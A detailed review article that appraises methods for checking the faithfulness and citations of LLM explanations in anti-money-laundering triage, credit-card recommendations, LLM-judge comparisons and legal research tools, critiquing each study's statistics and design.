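Torres and colleagues turn these checks into three scores. The first, the flip rate, is the share of alerts for which the system finds a valid edit within the budget, so a rate of 0.58 means it found one for 58 out of 100 alerts. A high flip rate is not always good, because when the evidence against a customer is overwhelming, no small edit should make the alert look innocent.

To measure faithfulness under removal, the researchers delete a "critical" cited item and run the LLM again. The system should then stop citing the item and adjust its "rationale/decision in the expected direction". A system that rewrites its reasons but never changes its recommendation might score well or badly, depending on whether the researchers read the slash as "or" or "and".

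Stability is the share of irrelevant edits, such as listing the café's nine deposits in a different order, that leave the decision unchanged. Removal faithfulness is hard to interpret without this score. A model that ignored the evidence might recommend escalation or monitoring at random, each half the time. In half of the tests where it had first escalated the café, it would switch to "monitor" after K1 was removed, and would appear to be responding to the removal.

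### The data and the six methods

The main data set, SynthAML, has 20,000 alerts and more than 16 million transactions. Jensen and colleagues based it only on alerts about private customers, so it excludes businesses like the café. About 17% of the alerts ended in a report to the authorities. The labels record how each alert ended at the bank, not whether the customer was laundering money.

Suzumura and Kanezashi (2021) describe *AMLSim*, a simulator that generates lists of transactions and alerts from accounts and laundering patterns that researchers specify. Researchers therefore know which accounts are laundering money, and can run counterfactual tests by deleting a pattern to see what changes. In *Realistic Synthetic Financial Transactions for Anti-Money Laundering Models*, Altman, Blanuša and colleagues (2023) count complete labels as an advantage over real data, in which much laundering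 is never detected. They also warn that earlier synthetic generators had significant shortcomings. A pattern that a programmer designed may be easier to recognise than one that a criminal tried to hide.

Torres and colleagues sort the alerts by date and use the earliest 70% for training, the next 10% for tuning and the latest 20% for testing. This split imitates a bank that learns from past cases to judge new ones. The method works less well on SynthAML, because Jensen and colleagues replaced each alert's date with a random one from the same quarter and ask users to split the data only at the start of a quarter. A cut at 70% of the alerts will usually fall inside a quarter and mix earlier and later alerts from that quarter.

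The study compares six methods:

- a threshold rule;
- a tabular model, which learns from summary figures such as average amounts and the number of counterparties;
- a graph model, which learns from the network of accounts around an alert;
- an LLM that receives only the alert summary and some transactions;
- an LLM with retrieved evidence and the citation contract, labelled RAG below;
- the full system, which adds the counterfactual checks.

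Torres and colleagues use PR-AUC, the area under the precision–recall curve, to compare how well these methods rank alerts. Precision is the share of escalated alerts that are truly suspicious, and recall is the share of suspicious alerts that the system escalates. Lowering the score cut-off for escalation raises recall but usually adds false alarms. The curve plots precision against recall at every cut-off, and the area under it is 1 if all suspicious alerts rank above all innocent ones.

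For example, suppose two of five alerts are suspicious and a method ranks them first and third. Precision is 1/1 at the first suspicious alert and 2/3 at the second. Averaging the two, a common way to calculate the area, gives 0.83. *GARG-AML against Smurfing* (2025) explains that random guessing gives a PR-AUC equal to the share of positives, so the same PR-AUC can be impressive on one data set and poor on another.

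### Results

The threshold rule had a PR-AUC of 0.41 and the tabular model 0.63. The other four methods did as follows:

| Measure | Graph model | LLM only | RAG | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PR-AUC | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Precision of escalations | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Recall of escalations | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Citation validity | – | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Evidence support | – | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
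| Flip rate | – | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| Removal faithfulness | – | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Numerical inconsistency rate | – | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Policy hallucination rate | – | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The last two rows are error rates, so lower is better. Numerical inconsistencies are amounts, totals, thresholds or time sequences that conflict with the evidence. Policy hallucinations are claims about policy that the policy collection doesn't contain.

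Torres and colleagues conclude that an LLM alone is a poor triage tool, that retrieval and citations make it competitive with the graph model, and that counterfactual checks improve it further. In a test set of 4,000 alerts with 680 suspicious ones, about what SynthAML would provide, the graph model would escalate roughly 1,050 alerts, including 483 of the suspicious ones. The full system would escalate about 960, catching 510 of the suspicious alerts and missing 170.

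With retrieval but without counterfactual checks, the LLM cited existing items 96% of the time, so after an item was removed it presumably seldom cited the missing one. Its removal faithfulness was still only 0.57. Most of the failures must therefore have been cases where the LLM dropped the citation but its reasons or recommendation did not change accordingly. Even the full system failed about one removal test in four.

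### How far the numbers support the conclusions

It is unclear which data produced these results, because Torres and colleagues used two main sources but give one overall table. A graph model needs data on who paid whom, and SynthAML has no counterparties, so the graph model's PR-AUC of 0.69 probably comes from AMLSim. The tabular model's PR-AUC of 0.63 is also surprisingly high for SynthAML. Jensen and colleagues measured ROC AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random suspicious alert above a random innocent one, which is 50% for guessing. Their gradient-boosted trees, the same type of model as the tabular baseline, reached 63.7% on the synthetic test data, and the best of their six models reached 64.1%. If the scores for suspicious and innocent alerts follow bell curves of equal width, a model with that ROC AUC would have a PR-AUC below 0.3 when 17% of alerts are suspicious. Better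 features, better tuning or easier data could each explain some of the gap.

The results also come without confidence intervals. If all 4,000 SynthAML test alerts went through the full system, each method's recall would have a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points, so the two-point difference in recall between RAG and the full system could easily be chance. Comparing the methods alert by alert would be more sensitive. The rise in removal faithfulness from 0.57 to 0.76 is too large to dismiss as chance unless the sample was tiny. Torres and colleagues tested one large and one small LLM but name neither, and they report only one figure per method, so readers can't tell which model the figure describes or repeat the experiment with it.

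The LLM alone and RAG differ in several ways at once. The LLM alone received no retrieved bundle, so it is unclear what its citation validity of 0.62 measures. Perhaps the alert summary and transactions had identifiers it could cite, and it invented the rest of its citations. If so, part of the rise to 0.96 with RAG comes from giving the LLM more items to cite. The same uncertainty affects the evidence support of the LLM alone. Its policy hallucination rate is easier to interpret, because the researchers could check its claims against the policy collection even though the LLM had not seen it.

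Retrieval also gives the LLM similar past cases. In the café's bundle, H1 includes the analyst's decision, and in AMLSim the researchers can generate case notes directly from the simulator's labels for laundering patterns. The LLM alone had no such examples, whereas the tabular and graph models learned from the training alerts. The rise in PR-AUC from 0.52 to 0.71 may come more from the past cases than from policy text or citations. Running RAG without the past cases would test this.

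Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues (2026) also found weak results for unaided LLMs. In *AMLworld-Compact*, they tested seven open-weight models on descriptions of transaction networks simulated with Altman and colleagues' generator. A third of the transactions in the evaluation set were illicit, and the models' precision was 32% to 34%, about the same as if they had flagged every transaction. But the prompts never marked which transaction the model was supposed to judge, and some left it out, so poor reasoning doesn't necessarily explain the results.

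The rise in PR-AUC from 0.71 to 0.75 suggests that checking explanations improves the ranking of alerts, but the reason is not obvious. The LLM may revise its answer after a failed check, or the validator may contribute information learned from labels, which Torres and colleagues say it may be trained on. If the validator's results influence the final recommendation or confidence score, the full system combines two predictors, and such combinations often outperform either predictor alone.

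Nitarach and colleagues ran the kind of control that could separate these explanations. They built a hybrid in which an LLM reconsidered transactions that a conventional model had cleared, within a group selected with the help of the true labels. The hybrid's F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, rose from 68.1% to 87.3%. They then replaced the LLM with the fixed answer "illicit" and the score was again 87.3%, so the gain came from how the group was selected. Torres and colleagues could run a similar control by giving the RAG variant the validator's score, without any counterfactual checks, and measuring how much of the four-point gain remains.

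The faithfulness scores have a similar problem. During operation, the full system keeps only edits that change the validator's result, and the flip rate then counts edits that do so. The RAG variant has no such filter, so its lower rate is expected. The re-run, in which the rationale must match the altered facts, is also close to the removal test. Some improvement is likely on tests that resemble checks the system already runs, and it may not carry over to other kinds of edits.

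This has a precedent in older research on explanations. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) examined scores that compare a model's output with and without the words an explanation identifies as important. Because texts with deleted words look unlike normal ones, they could greatly inflate these scores without changing the model's predictions or explanations on ordinary inputs. Nothing suggests that Torres and colleagues did this deliberately. A fairer test would use edits written by people who did not help build the filter.

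The stability score would help rule out noise, but Torres and colleagues define it without reporting any values. They also refer to a counterfactual protocol in Section 4.7, but the paper's Section 4 ends at 4.6. The missing protocol might have explained which items count as "critical" and who decides the expected direction.

### A test with its errors on display

*Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026) shows why such details matter in a simpler task. It tested whether LLMs could clear customers whose names resemble those on sanctions lists. Huyut recorded his hypotheses before running any model on the study data, named the three models and gave confidence intervals. The study used synthetic customers and real sanctions lists, and the models followed a written policy that tolerates small errors in a date of birth. Their miss rate had to be no more than two percentage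 points higher than that of a simple rule applying the same policy.

All three models initially met the safety standard. Huyut then investigated the rule's misses and found a bug in his data. For 21 customers, a supposedly minor error in the date of birth was large enough to count as a real conflict under the policy. The rule had correctly cleared them, but the study had counted each one as a miss. Without these customers, the rule missed nobody, while the models missed 1.6% to 2.2% of the listed people who had triggered an alert. The upper confidence limits were now 2.5 to 3.2 points above the rule, so none of the models met the standard. The paper gives the counts, the margin and the intervals, so readers can follow this reversal.

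Huyut also found that one model cleared alerts even though its own rationale called for escalation. The acceptance rule of Torres and colleagues could fail to catch this error because it compares the new rationale with the edited facts, not with the LLM's recommendation. The models also missed listed people, even though they described the date-of-birth comparison correctly in more than 98% of alerts.

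### Trials on real alerts

Torres and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their study. Public data sets don't contain the three triage outcomes, so the researchers derived them by labelling suspicious alerts "escalate" and clearly normal ones "dismiss", and using a score range or a policy threshold to define "monitor". Real banks have other categories and thresholds. The system may also have learned the quirks of synthetic laundering patterns, and its gains may not transfer to a bank with messy data and changing customers. The study covers only triage, not the later investigation or the drafting of reports.

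Torres and colleagues propose introducing the system in stages. The first stage would use synthetic data to check that the software works and to study how it fails. The bank would then run the system in shadow mode on its own historical alerts, under strict privacy controls, without acting on its recommendations. It would use the system on live alerts only after that, with conservative limits and human approval. Torres and colleagues also want experienced investigators to judge whether the counterfactuals are useful. Historical alerts would provide the real profiles, policy versions and case notes that the synthetic data lack, but their recorded outcomes could be wrong, since an analyst may have dismissed an alert about a guilty customer.

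The computing required will affect how many alerts receive the checks. The café example would take eight LLM calls: one draft, one repair, two re-runs for edits and four re-runs that each remove one supporting item. Torres and colleagues suggest scoring every alert with a method that needs little computing, then using the full procedure only for the riskiest or most ambiguous ones, with one or two counterfactuals each. This is reasonable for a bank with limited computing power, but an alert wrongly scored as harmless would never reach the checks. Gabani (2026), in *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows*, surveyed 18 sources on fraud and investigation and found none that gave clear figures for the time or money spent per decision. None gave evidence of calibration either, so a bank has little basis for trusting a confidence score of 0.7.

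*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) reports a small trial on live alerts for a related task: finding money mules, people who let criminals move funds through their accounts. The system uses an LLM to explain each alert, and three full-time analysts worked with it for a month. The yield rate, in effect the share of alerts worth an analyst's time, was 89%, compared with 61% for the bank's existing rules, and monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302. The comparison covers the whole system, including a new detection model, so the LLM's contribution is unknown. The analysts said the explanations made triage easier and drew their attention to warning signs they did not usually monitor. Their feedback is good evidence that the explanations were plausible and helpful to them, but it does not show that they were faithful.

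## Credit-card recommendations: checking claims against a fixed schema

Gupta tested his verifier, VERITYGATE, on credit-card recommendations, where a conventional program chooses cards for a customer and the LLM only explains the choice. This is an easier problem than explaining a money-laundering alert, which has no single correct rationale because the bank's policy leaves room for judgement and the LLM weighs the evidence itself.

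### The optimiser decides and the LLM narrates

The program is an optimiser that takes a customer's spending profile and finds the combination of one to three cards with the highest net value. In a simplified version, *x*ⱼ is 1 if the customer takes card *j* and 0 otherwise, *y*ᵢⱼ is the spending in category *i* that goes on card *j*, *r*ᵢⱼ is the reward rate and *f*ⱼ is the annual fee. The optimiser maximises

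Σ *r*ᵢⱼ *y*ᵢⱼ − Σ *f*ⱼ *x*ⱼ

within limits such as the customer's total spending in each category and the maximum of three cards. Real cards complicate the sum with caps, for instance a high rate on groceries that drops once the customer has spent a certain amount.

The optimiser calculates every figure, so software can list in advance all the cards, categories and amounts in its results. If an LLM chose the cards itself, there would be no such list, and a reviewer would have to judge whether its reasons were good. However, the list is only as accurate as the optimiser's inputs.

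### The evidence graph and its digest

Software turns the optimiser's output into a graph whose nodes are evidence items and whose edges connect related items. Each item has an identifier and a type. For example, a "winner by category" item records the best and second-best cards for a category such as dining. A "fee break-even" item gives a card's annual fee and its break-even amount, and a "cap hit" item records that spending has reached a cap. A typical graph has 14 to 22 items. It also lists the allowed entities, such as card and category names, and the allowed numbers, of which there are typically 80 to 110.

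The software then sorts the graph's items, puts their fields in a fixed order, and calculates a digest of the graph with SHA-256, a standard function that turns any data into a short string and in practice gives a different string for different data. The fixed order ensures that the same evidence always produces the same digest. An examiner who receives the graph two years later can recalculate the digest and compare it with the one on file. If anyone has altered even one fee, the two will differ. The digest cannot restore a graph that the lender failed to keep, or show whether the fees in the graph were correct when the digest was calculated.

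### Four checks on each claim

The citation contract here asks for a list of separate claims instead of a paragraph. Each claim has an identifier, a type, a text, and three lists that declare which evidence items, entities and numbers the text uses. The verifier, which involves no LLM, checks these declarations:

1. Every declared evidence identifier exists in the graph.
2. Every declared entity is on the allowed list.
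3. Every declared number matches an allowed number exactly, character by character. The numbers 0 to 3 always pass.
4. The claim cites the type of evidence that its own type requires.

The fourth check uses these rules, which are specific to credit cards:

| Claim type | Evidence it must cite |
|---|---|
| Comparison of cards | Winner by category |
| Fee justification | Fee break-even |
| Assumption | Assumption |
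| Switch of cards at a spending cap | Cap hit and, if the graph has one, an allocation of spending |
| Allocation of spending | None |
| Threshold | None |

Gupta illustrates the checks with examples he reconstructed from the test output and simplified. One is an LLM-generated claim that the card us-bank-altitude-go earns $1031.00 and, with no credits and no fee, has a net value of the same amount. The claim, a fee justification, passes because it cites a fee break-even item that exists, and because the card and the number 1031.00 are both on the allowed list.

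A second claim, "citi-strata-elite wins DINING (delta $691.60 over amex-gold)", cites the right type of evidence and an allowed number, but amex-gold is not an allowed entity, so the verifier rejects the claim and reports the problem. The comparison could still be correct, since the $691.60 margin is among the optimiser's figures. The verifier also rejects the LLM's claim that the Capital One Savor card pays 4% on dining, because 4 is not an allowed number. The LLM may have learned the rate in training.

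An example of the fourth kind of failure would be a claim that a card's rewards justify its fee, citing the item that names the best card for dining. That item exists and may well be relevant, but it doesn't contain the break-even amount.

### One repair pass, then deletion

If any claims fail, the system can send the original prompt back to the LLM with up to ten error messages and ask for a corrected list. It checks the new list and keeps whichever list has fewer failing claims. It then deletes the claims that still fail and joins the text of the rest into the explanation the customer reads.

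Torres and colleagues left open what to do with output that fails again after the repair, and deleting it is a solution. Deletion suits a list of independent claims better than an argument. If an LLM wrote one claim in favour of a card and another about its high fee, and only the second failed and was deleted, the customer would read an accurate but one-sided explanation.

### The test and its results

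Gupta combined 50 artificial spending profiles with three goals (cashback, flexible points and points in a particular programme) to get 150 cases. GPT-4o-mini, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 each explained every case twice, once from a "grounded" prompt and once from an "ungrounded" one. The grounded prompt included the whole evidence graph and both allowed lists, while the ungrounded prompt gave only the goal, the chosen cards and a few totals. Gupta generated 900 explanations this way without repair and another 900 with one repair pass.

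Before the test, he committed himself to two main measures. Claim survival is the share of claims that pass all four checks, and volume is the number of verified claims per explanation. The grounded prompts gave these results:

| Measure | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.3 70B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim survival before repair | 19.7% | 40.1% | 52.1% |
| Claim survival after repair | 28.0% | 41.3% | 54.3% |
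| Verified claims per explanation before repair | 1.60 | 4.29 | 7.15 |
| Verified claims per explanation after repair | 1.74 | 3.58 | 6.67 |

The repair pass clearly improved claim survival for GPT-4o-mini, improved it slightly for Sonnet, and made no detectable difference for Llama. However, Llama lost 0.71 claims per explanation and Sonnet lost 0.47, both more than chance would explain. GPT-4o-mini gained 0.14 claims per explanation, which could be chance.

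Dividing volume by survival rate gives the number of claims submitted, which helps explain why the two measures can diverge. Across the 150 cases, GPT-4o-mini submitted about 1,220 claims before repair, of which 240 passed, and about 930 after repair, of which 261 passed. Its survival rate rose mainly because it submitted some 300 fewer bad claims, which the system would have deleted before customers saw them. Sonnet's survival rate also rose, but customers received fewer claims from it.

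Gupta attributes the losses to the models becoming more conservative and abandoning claims they could not support. His selection rule, which keeps the list with fewer failed claims, may also contribute. If the first list has seven verified claims and six failed ones, and the second has three verified and five failed, the system keeps the second. A rule that kept the list with more verified claims would avoid this.

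Volume is no better as the only measure, since an LLM could raise it by stating the same fee in five ways, and a high count doesn't show how much the system discards. An average also hides explanations with no verified claims left, which made up 24.7% of GPT-4o-mini's grounded explanations and 1.3% of Sonnet's after the repair pass.

A high survival rate also doesn't mean that the LLM had good evidence. Before repair, GPT-4o-mini's claims survived more often with the ungrounded prompt (26.1%) than with the grounded one (19.7%), although fewer claims per explanation reached the customer (1.29 against 1.60). With less evidence, the model wrote shorter texts with fewer names and figures that could fail. The survival rate also leaves out claims too malformed for the software to read, and nobody can now count them because Gupta did not keep the raw lists.

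### Why claim types caused most failures

After repair, the claim-type rules accounted for nearly all the remaining failures. They affected 97.0% of GPT-4o-mini's failing claims, 98.7% of Llama's and all 841 of Sonnet's. Sonnet made almost no other errors, with one wrong number in 150 explanations.

To find out what was going wrong, Gupta ran a small repeat with fuller records, which produced 139 type failures. In 138 of them, the LLM cited evidence, but not of the required type. For instance, 25 of the 40 failing fee justifications cited a winner-by-category item.

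The prompt is partly responsible because it shows the type of each evidence item but doesn't state which type each claim must cite, so the LLM learns the rule only from the error messages. Many claims still failed after the models saw those messages, and a second repair pass with Sonnet added 0.77 percentage points to survival, which may be due to chance. Gupta proposes restricting the output format so that the LLM is less free to pair a claim with the wrong evidence. Stating the rules in the first prompt would be simpler, but he doesn't report trying it.

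### True claims that fail and false claims that pass

Before repair, the verifier rejected 80.3% of GPT-4o-mini's claims. As Gupta stresses, this is not the share of false claims, because a claim can be true and still have the wrong type of citation or fail the number check. One claim correctly gave the spending on two cards as $2400.00 and $6000.00, but the verifier rejected it because the LLM declared the second amount as 6000.0 and the allowed list had 6000.00. GPT-4o-mini made 388 number errors before repair, and the published counts don't separate wrong amounts from correct ones in the wrong format.

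Converting both strings to numbers before comparing them would remove this problem. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) goes further and lets each application choose its tolerance. A drug dose might have to match exactly, while a growth rate of 5.7% could pass as "6%" if the policy permits rounding to whole numbers. More flexible matching needs more parsing, which introduces its own errors. *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026) compared a code verifier with an LLM on 744 checks of telephone conversations. Reviewers sided with the code in eight disagreements and with the LLM in seven. All of the code's errors came from parsing speech, where a payment might be spoken as "sixty-five fifty-two".

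Another remedy is to add a third verdict, abstention. *VeriFin* (2026) describes a verifier for figures from company filings that accepts consistent claims, rejects inconsistent ones, and abstains when it cannot establish the necessary support. With a similar option, VERITYGATE could send a fee claim with the wrong citation to a reviewer instead of treating it like an invented fee.

False claims can also pass, because the verifier reads only the declarations. In one case that passed, the text referred to "general purchases", which was not an allowed entity, but the LLM had left its lists empty. The rules require no evidence for claims about the allocation of spending, so such a claim can pass with no declarations. Solatorio's scheme closes part of this gap by displaying any number without a link to a source record as unverified, but it does not cover names or reasoning.

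The number check is also weak because it only confirms that a number occurs somewhere in the graph, not that the claim attaches it to the right quantity. In a sample graph that Gupta prints, the Chase Sapphire Preferred card has a fee of $95.00 and a break-even amount of $1267.00. Suppose the LLM writes that the card's annual fee is $1267.00 and cites that item. The false claim passes because the identifier exists, the card and the number are on the allowed lists, and the item is of the right type. Similarly, a claim that a card pays 3% on travel would pass whatever the true rate, because the number 3 is always allowed.

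A true claim may also have had nothing to do with the recommendation. Gupta uses "faithfulness" to mean that the declarations agree with the evidence, which does not require them to name what influenced the decision. A card can be the best one for dining but be recommended because of the customer's grocery spending. This is easy to test with an optimiser by setting the dining spending to zero, running it again and checking whether it still recommends the card. VERITYGATE does not include such a test.

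### Small studies with human raters

Three people with computer-science backgrounds checked 25 claims for Gupta without seeing the verifier's results. They judged whether each claim mentioned only entities and numbers from the evidence, which is roughly what the second and third checks are meant to test. The majority judgment matched the verifier's on 12 of the 24 claims that could be compared. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.02.

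All three raters accepted four claims that the verifier had rejected, mainly because they treated amounts like 2400.0 and 2400.00 as equal. They also all rejected the "general purchases" claim, which the verifier had passed. Gupta writes that these five claims explain most of the gap, but they are only five of the 12 disagreements. The raters agreed with one another in 74% of comparisons on average. Gupta sees their disagreements as an argument for a mechanical check, since software gives the same answer every time, but this also means the verifier will always reject 6000.0 for its missing zero.

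The second study is better evidence for the claim-type rules. Three raters looked at 25 claims that had failed the fourth check and judged whether the cited evidence reasonably supported them. The majority agreed with the verifier on 22. One rater was more lenient and accepted a record of the final totals as support for a comparison between cards, which Gupta considers a defensible standard. Because the sample included only rejected claims, a rater who objected to everything would have agreed with the verifier completely, and the study cannot measure how many poor citations the rules accept.

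### An LLM judge that favours the first text

GPT-4o's preference for the unchecked explanations comes from 150 pairs, each of which it judged twice, with the order reversed the second time. It chose whichever text came first in 83% of the 300 calls, and it changed its preferred text when the order changed in 66% of pairs. In the other 34%, it chose the same text both times, once in first position and once in second, so these pairs account for 17 of the 83 percentage points. The remaining 66 points must have come from GPT-4o choosing the first text both times in practically every pair where its preference changed.

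That leaves about 51 pairs in which the content seems to have determined the result, and the unchecked text usually won these. The checked texts may have read badly, since deletion leaves a string of separate claims. Some may also have been empty, but this is unlikely to be the main reason, because Sonnet's explanations were almost never empty and did worst.

GPT-4o is not always this sensitive to order. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measured how far 21 LLM judges were from choosing the first answer 50% of the time. On MT-Bench, a widely used set of answers with human ratings, GPT-4o was off by 4.5 percentage points, compared with 33 in the credit-card test. The position a model favours can also change. GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), but in *BayesJudge* (2026) it chose the second in 83% of the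 cases where order affected its verdict. A correction based on one task may therefore increase the bias on another, so it is safest to judge every pair in both orders.

Discarding the unstable verdicts also makes sense. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) compared the first-order verdicts of four judges with reference answers. The verdicts matched the reference answers in 60% to 69% of the pairs where the preference was stable, and in 47% to 51% of the others, which is about chance level.

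### Newer models and simpler alternatives

Two of the three narrators are old. Norman and colleagues list release dates of July 2024 for GPT-4o-mini and December 2024 for Llama 3.3, compared with February 2026 for Sonnet 4.6 and March 2026 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Newer models may explain an optimiser's results better. On *OR-Space* (2026), a benchmark of industrial optimisation tasks, GPT-4o scores 51.83 for explanation and GPT-5.4 scores 81.43. These scores don't show whether GPT-5.4 would cite the right type of evidence, which Sonnet still had difficulty doing. Gupta has released the code and data for the VERITYGATE test, but nobody appears to have published a replication with these models or newer ones.

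Gupta also did not compare the LLMs with a fixed template. Since the optimiser supplies every fact, a short program could insert the card, the fee and the rewards into a standard sentence without inventing anything. He suggests such a template only as a fallback for explanations with no verified claims. A lender would have to decide whether customers gain enough from the LLM's more flexible wording to justify the verifier, the repair pass and the deleted claims.

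*VerifiQuant* (2026) describes a design between the two. An LLM helps choose the right calculation for a financial question and extracts the inputs from the text. Ordinary code then checks the inputs and computes the answer. The system records the inputs and the checks, so a reviewer can rerun the calculation. If the LLM extracts the wrong amount, the answer can still be wrong, but the reviewer can see which amount the system used.

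## Legal and medical tools: whether cited sources support the statements

Legal and medical questions don't come with a list of permitted names and numbers like the one VERITYGATE relies on. A lawyer's research tool answers from long court opinions that use different words from the answer. Matching names and figures, as the money-laundering verifier does, would not reveal that the tool had presented the losing side's argument as the court's ruling. To check such an answer, someone has to split it into statements, open each cited source and check whether it entails the statement, meaning that a reader who accepts the source must also accept the statement.

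### Citation recall and citation precision

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) turned this procedure into two scores. Its benchmark, ALCE, gives an LLM a question and several 100-word passages, and treats each sentence of the answer as a statement. A separate model, trained to recognise entailment, compares the statements with the passages.

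Let φ(*C*, *s*) be 1 if the passages *C*, read together, entail the statement *s*, and 0 if they don't. A statement's citation recall is 1 if it cites at least one passage and φ = 1 for all its cited passages combined. Otherwise it is 0. Each citation has a precision of 0 if its statement's recall is 0 or if the citation is irrelevant, and 1 otherwise. A citation is irrelevant if its passage doesn't entail the statement by itself and the other cited passages together do. An answer's citation recall is the average over its statements, and its citation precision is the average over its citations.

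In this invented example, a tenant has asked how to recover a deposit:

| Statement | Cited passages | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The landlord must return the deposit within 30 days. | A: Landlords must return deposits within 30 days. | 1 | A: 1 |
| The landlord may deduct unpaid rent and repair costs. | B: Landlords may deduct unpaid rent. C: Landlords may deduct repair costs. | 1 | B: 1, C: 1 |
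| A landlord who misses the deadline owes double the deposit. | D: A landlord who misses the deadline in bad faith owes double the deposit. | 0 | D: 0 |
| The tenant can sue in the small-claims court. | E: Tenants may sue for deposits in the small-claims court. F: Landlords must keep deposits in a separate account. | 1 | E: 1, F: 0 |

Citation recall is 3/4 (0.75), and citation precision is 4/6 (0.67). B and C both count because the second statement needs both. D fails because the answer leaves out the condition of bad faith.

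High citation scores don't guarantee a good answer. Gao and colleagues found that copying the top search result and citing it gives almost perfect citation scores. Correct answers can also lack support from the passages they cite. In one test, ChatGPT answered without any passages, and software then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence. The answers contained 38.3% of the expected facts, close to the 40.4% that ChatGPT achieved with passages in the prompt, but citation recall was only 26.7%, compared with 73.6% when the prompt included passages.

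### The Stanford audit of legal research tools

The 17% to 33% range for legal research systems comes from *Hallucination-Free?* by Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024). They tested Lexis+ AI, from LexisNexis, and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. Ask Practical Law AI searches only the company's own articles for practising lawyers. For comparison, they tested GPT-4 without retrieval.

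The researchers registered their 202 questions before the test, so they could not select the ones that caused errors. Eighty were general legal questions, including some from bar exam preparation, and 70 depended on the jurisdiction or on a change in the law. Another 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The tests ran from March to May 2024.

One of three graders scored each answer by hand. A fourth grader, who had seen only the written instructions, rescored 48 answers and agreed with the original grade in 85.4% of cases (Cohen's kappa 0.77). The graders counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement, or if it was correct but cited a source that didn't support it or didn't apply. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete.

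| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 17% |

All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4. Ask Practical Law AI matches Lexis+ AI in the last column mainly because it often gave no usable answer. Excluding incomplete answers, the hallucinated share is about 21% for Lexis+ AI, 44% for Westlaw and 46% for Ask Practical Law AI. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, and longer answers leave more room for error. With 202 questions, sampling error alone is about five to seven percentage points either way.

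### The vendors' replies

The first version of the study covered Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) objected that the researchers had quoted a Thomson Reuters executive's claim that retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero" without mentioning that he was talking about the Westlaw tool, which they had not tested. Magesh and colleagues reply that the company had refused them access three times and granted it only after they published. They then added the Westlaw tool, which hallucinated about twice as often as the other two.

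Thomson Reuters also said, in a statement reproduced on the library news site infoDOCKET, that Ask Practical Law AI is not meant for research into primary law, such as statutes and cases. This reasonably explains many of its incomplete answers, but not why it misreported the company's own articles. Asked about gun purchases in the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals region, the tool answered that a domestic-violence restraining order could bar someone from buying a firearm. The company article it cited reported that the region's appeals court had found the federal ban on gun possession by people under such orders unconstitutional.

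*Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (Artificial Lawyer, 2024) reports that the company's internal tests found the Westlaw tool about 90% accurate "based on how our customers use it". Both this figure and Stanford's 42% could be correct, because the Stanford questions were deliberately hard. Magesh and colleagues state that their rates do not estimate the error rate in ordinary use. Outsiders cannot check the 90% figure, because only the vendors know what customers ask.

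LexisNexis told Artificial Lawyer that its own data suggested a much lower rate of hallucination (*Stanford GenAI Study Debacle*, 2024). In its public response, *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, the company promised "not perfection" but that all linked citations would be hallucination-free. This promise counts only an invented source as a hallucination. As Magesh and colleagues point out, a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* under every answer would keep the promise, whether or not the case supported the answer.

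### Real sources, wrong conclusions

Some of the tools' answers misstated a relevant source. In *Robers v. United States*, a case about repaying a fraudulent loan, the Supreme Court held that collateral the lender receives does not count as a return of part of the money. Westlaw's tool cited the case for the opposite rule. It also reported that the court in *Bragg v. Linden Research* had recognised users' intellectual property in the online game *Second Life*, when the court was only describing an announcement by the defendant. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) also said that the Westlaw and LexisNexis tools "often cite to cases that do not stand for the principles" attributed to them.

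Other answers relied on a source that no longer applied. In a trial run before the main test, Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion law with the "undue burden" standard, which the Supreme Court abandoned in 2022. It linked to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that describes the old standard and that no court had overturned. An entailment check could well pass this answer, since the cited passage contains the rule. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) therefore argues that a test of legal answers must also cover the jurisdiction, the date, the court, the stage of the proceedings and the status of the source.

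The medical equivalent is evidence about a different group of patients. For instance, an article on adults may support a statement about the usual dose of a drug, but the statement is dangerous if the patient is a child. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, treats whether a source suits the intended use as a separate question, to be asked after establishing that the source exists and supports the claim. The answer depends on the population studied and how recent the evidence is.

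A claim can also be stronger than its source, like the third statement about the tenant's deposit. Ask Practical Law AI wrote that the rule admitting a dying person's statements as evidence "could theoretically apply to any case" that met its conditions, but the rule covers only homicide prosecutions and civil cases. Such errors are easy to miss because the source supports most of the sentence. A medical answer might leave out "in some patients" or "in the short term".

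### Why retrieval leaves these errors in place

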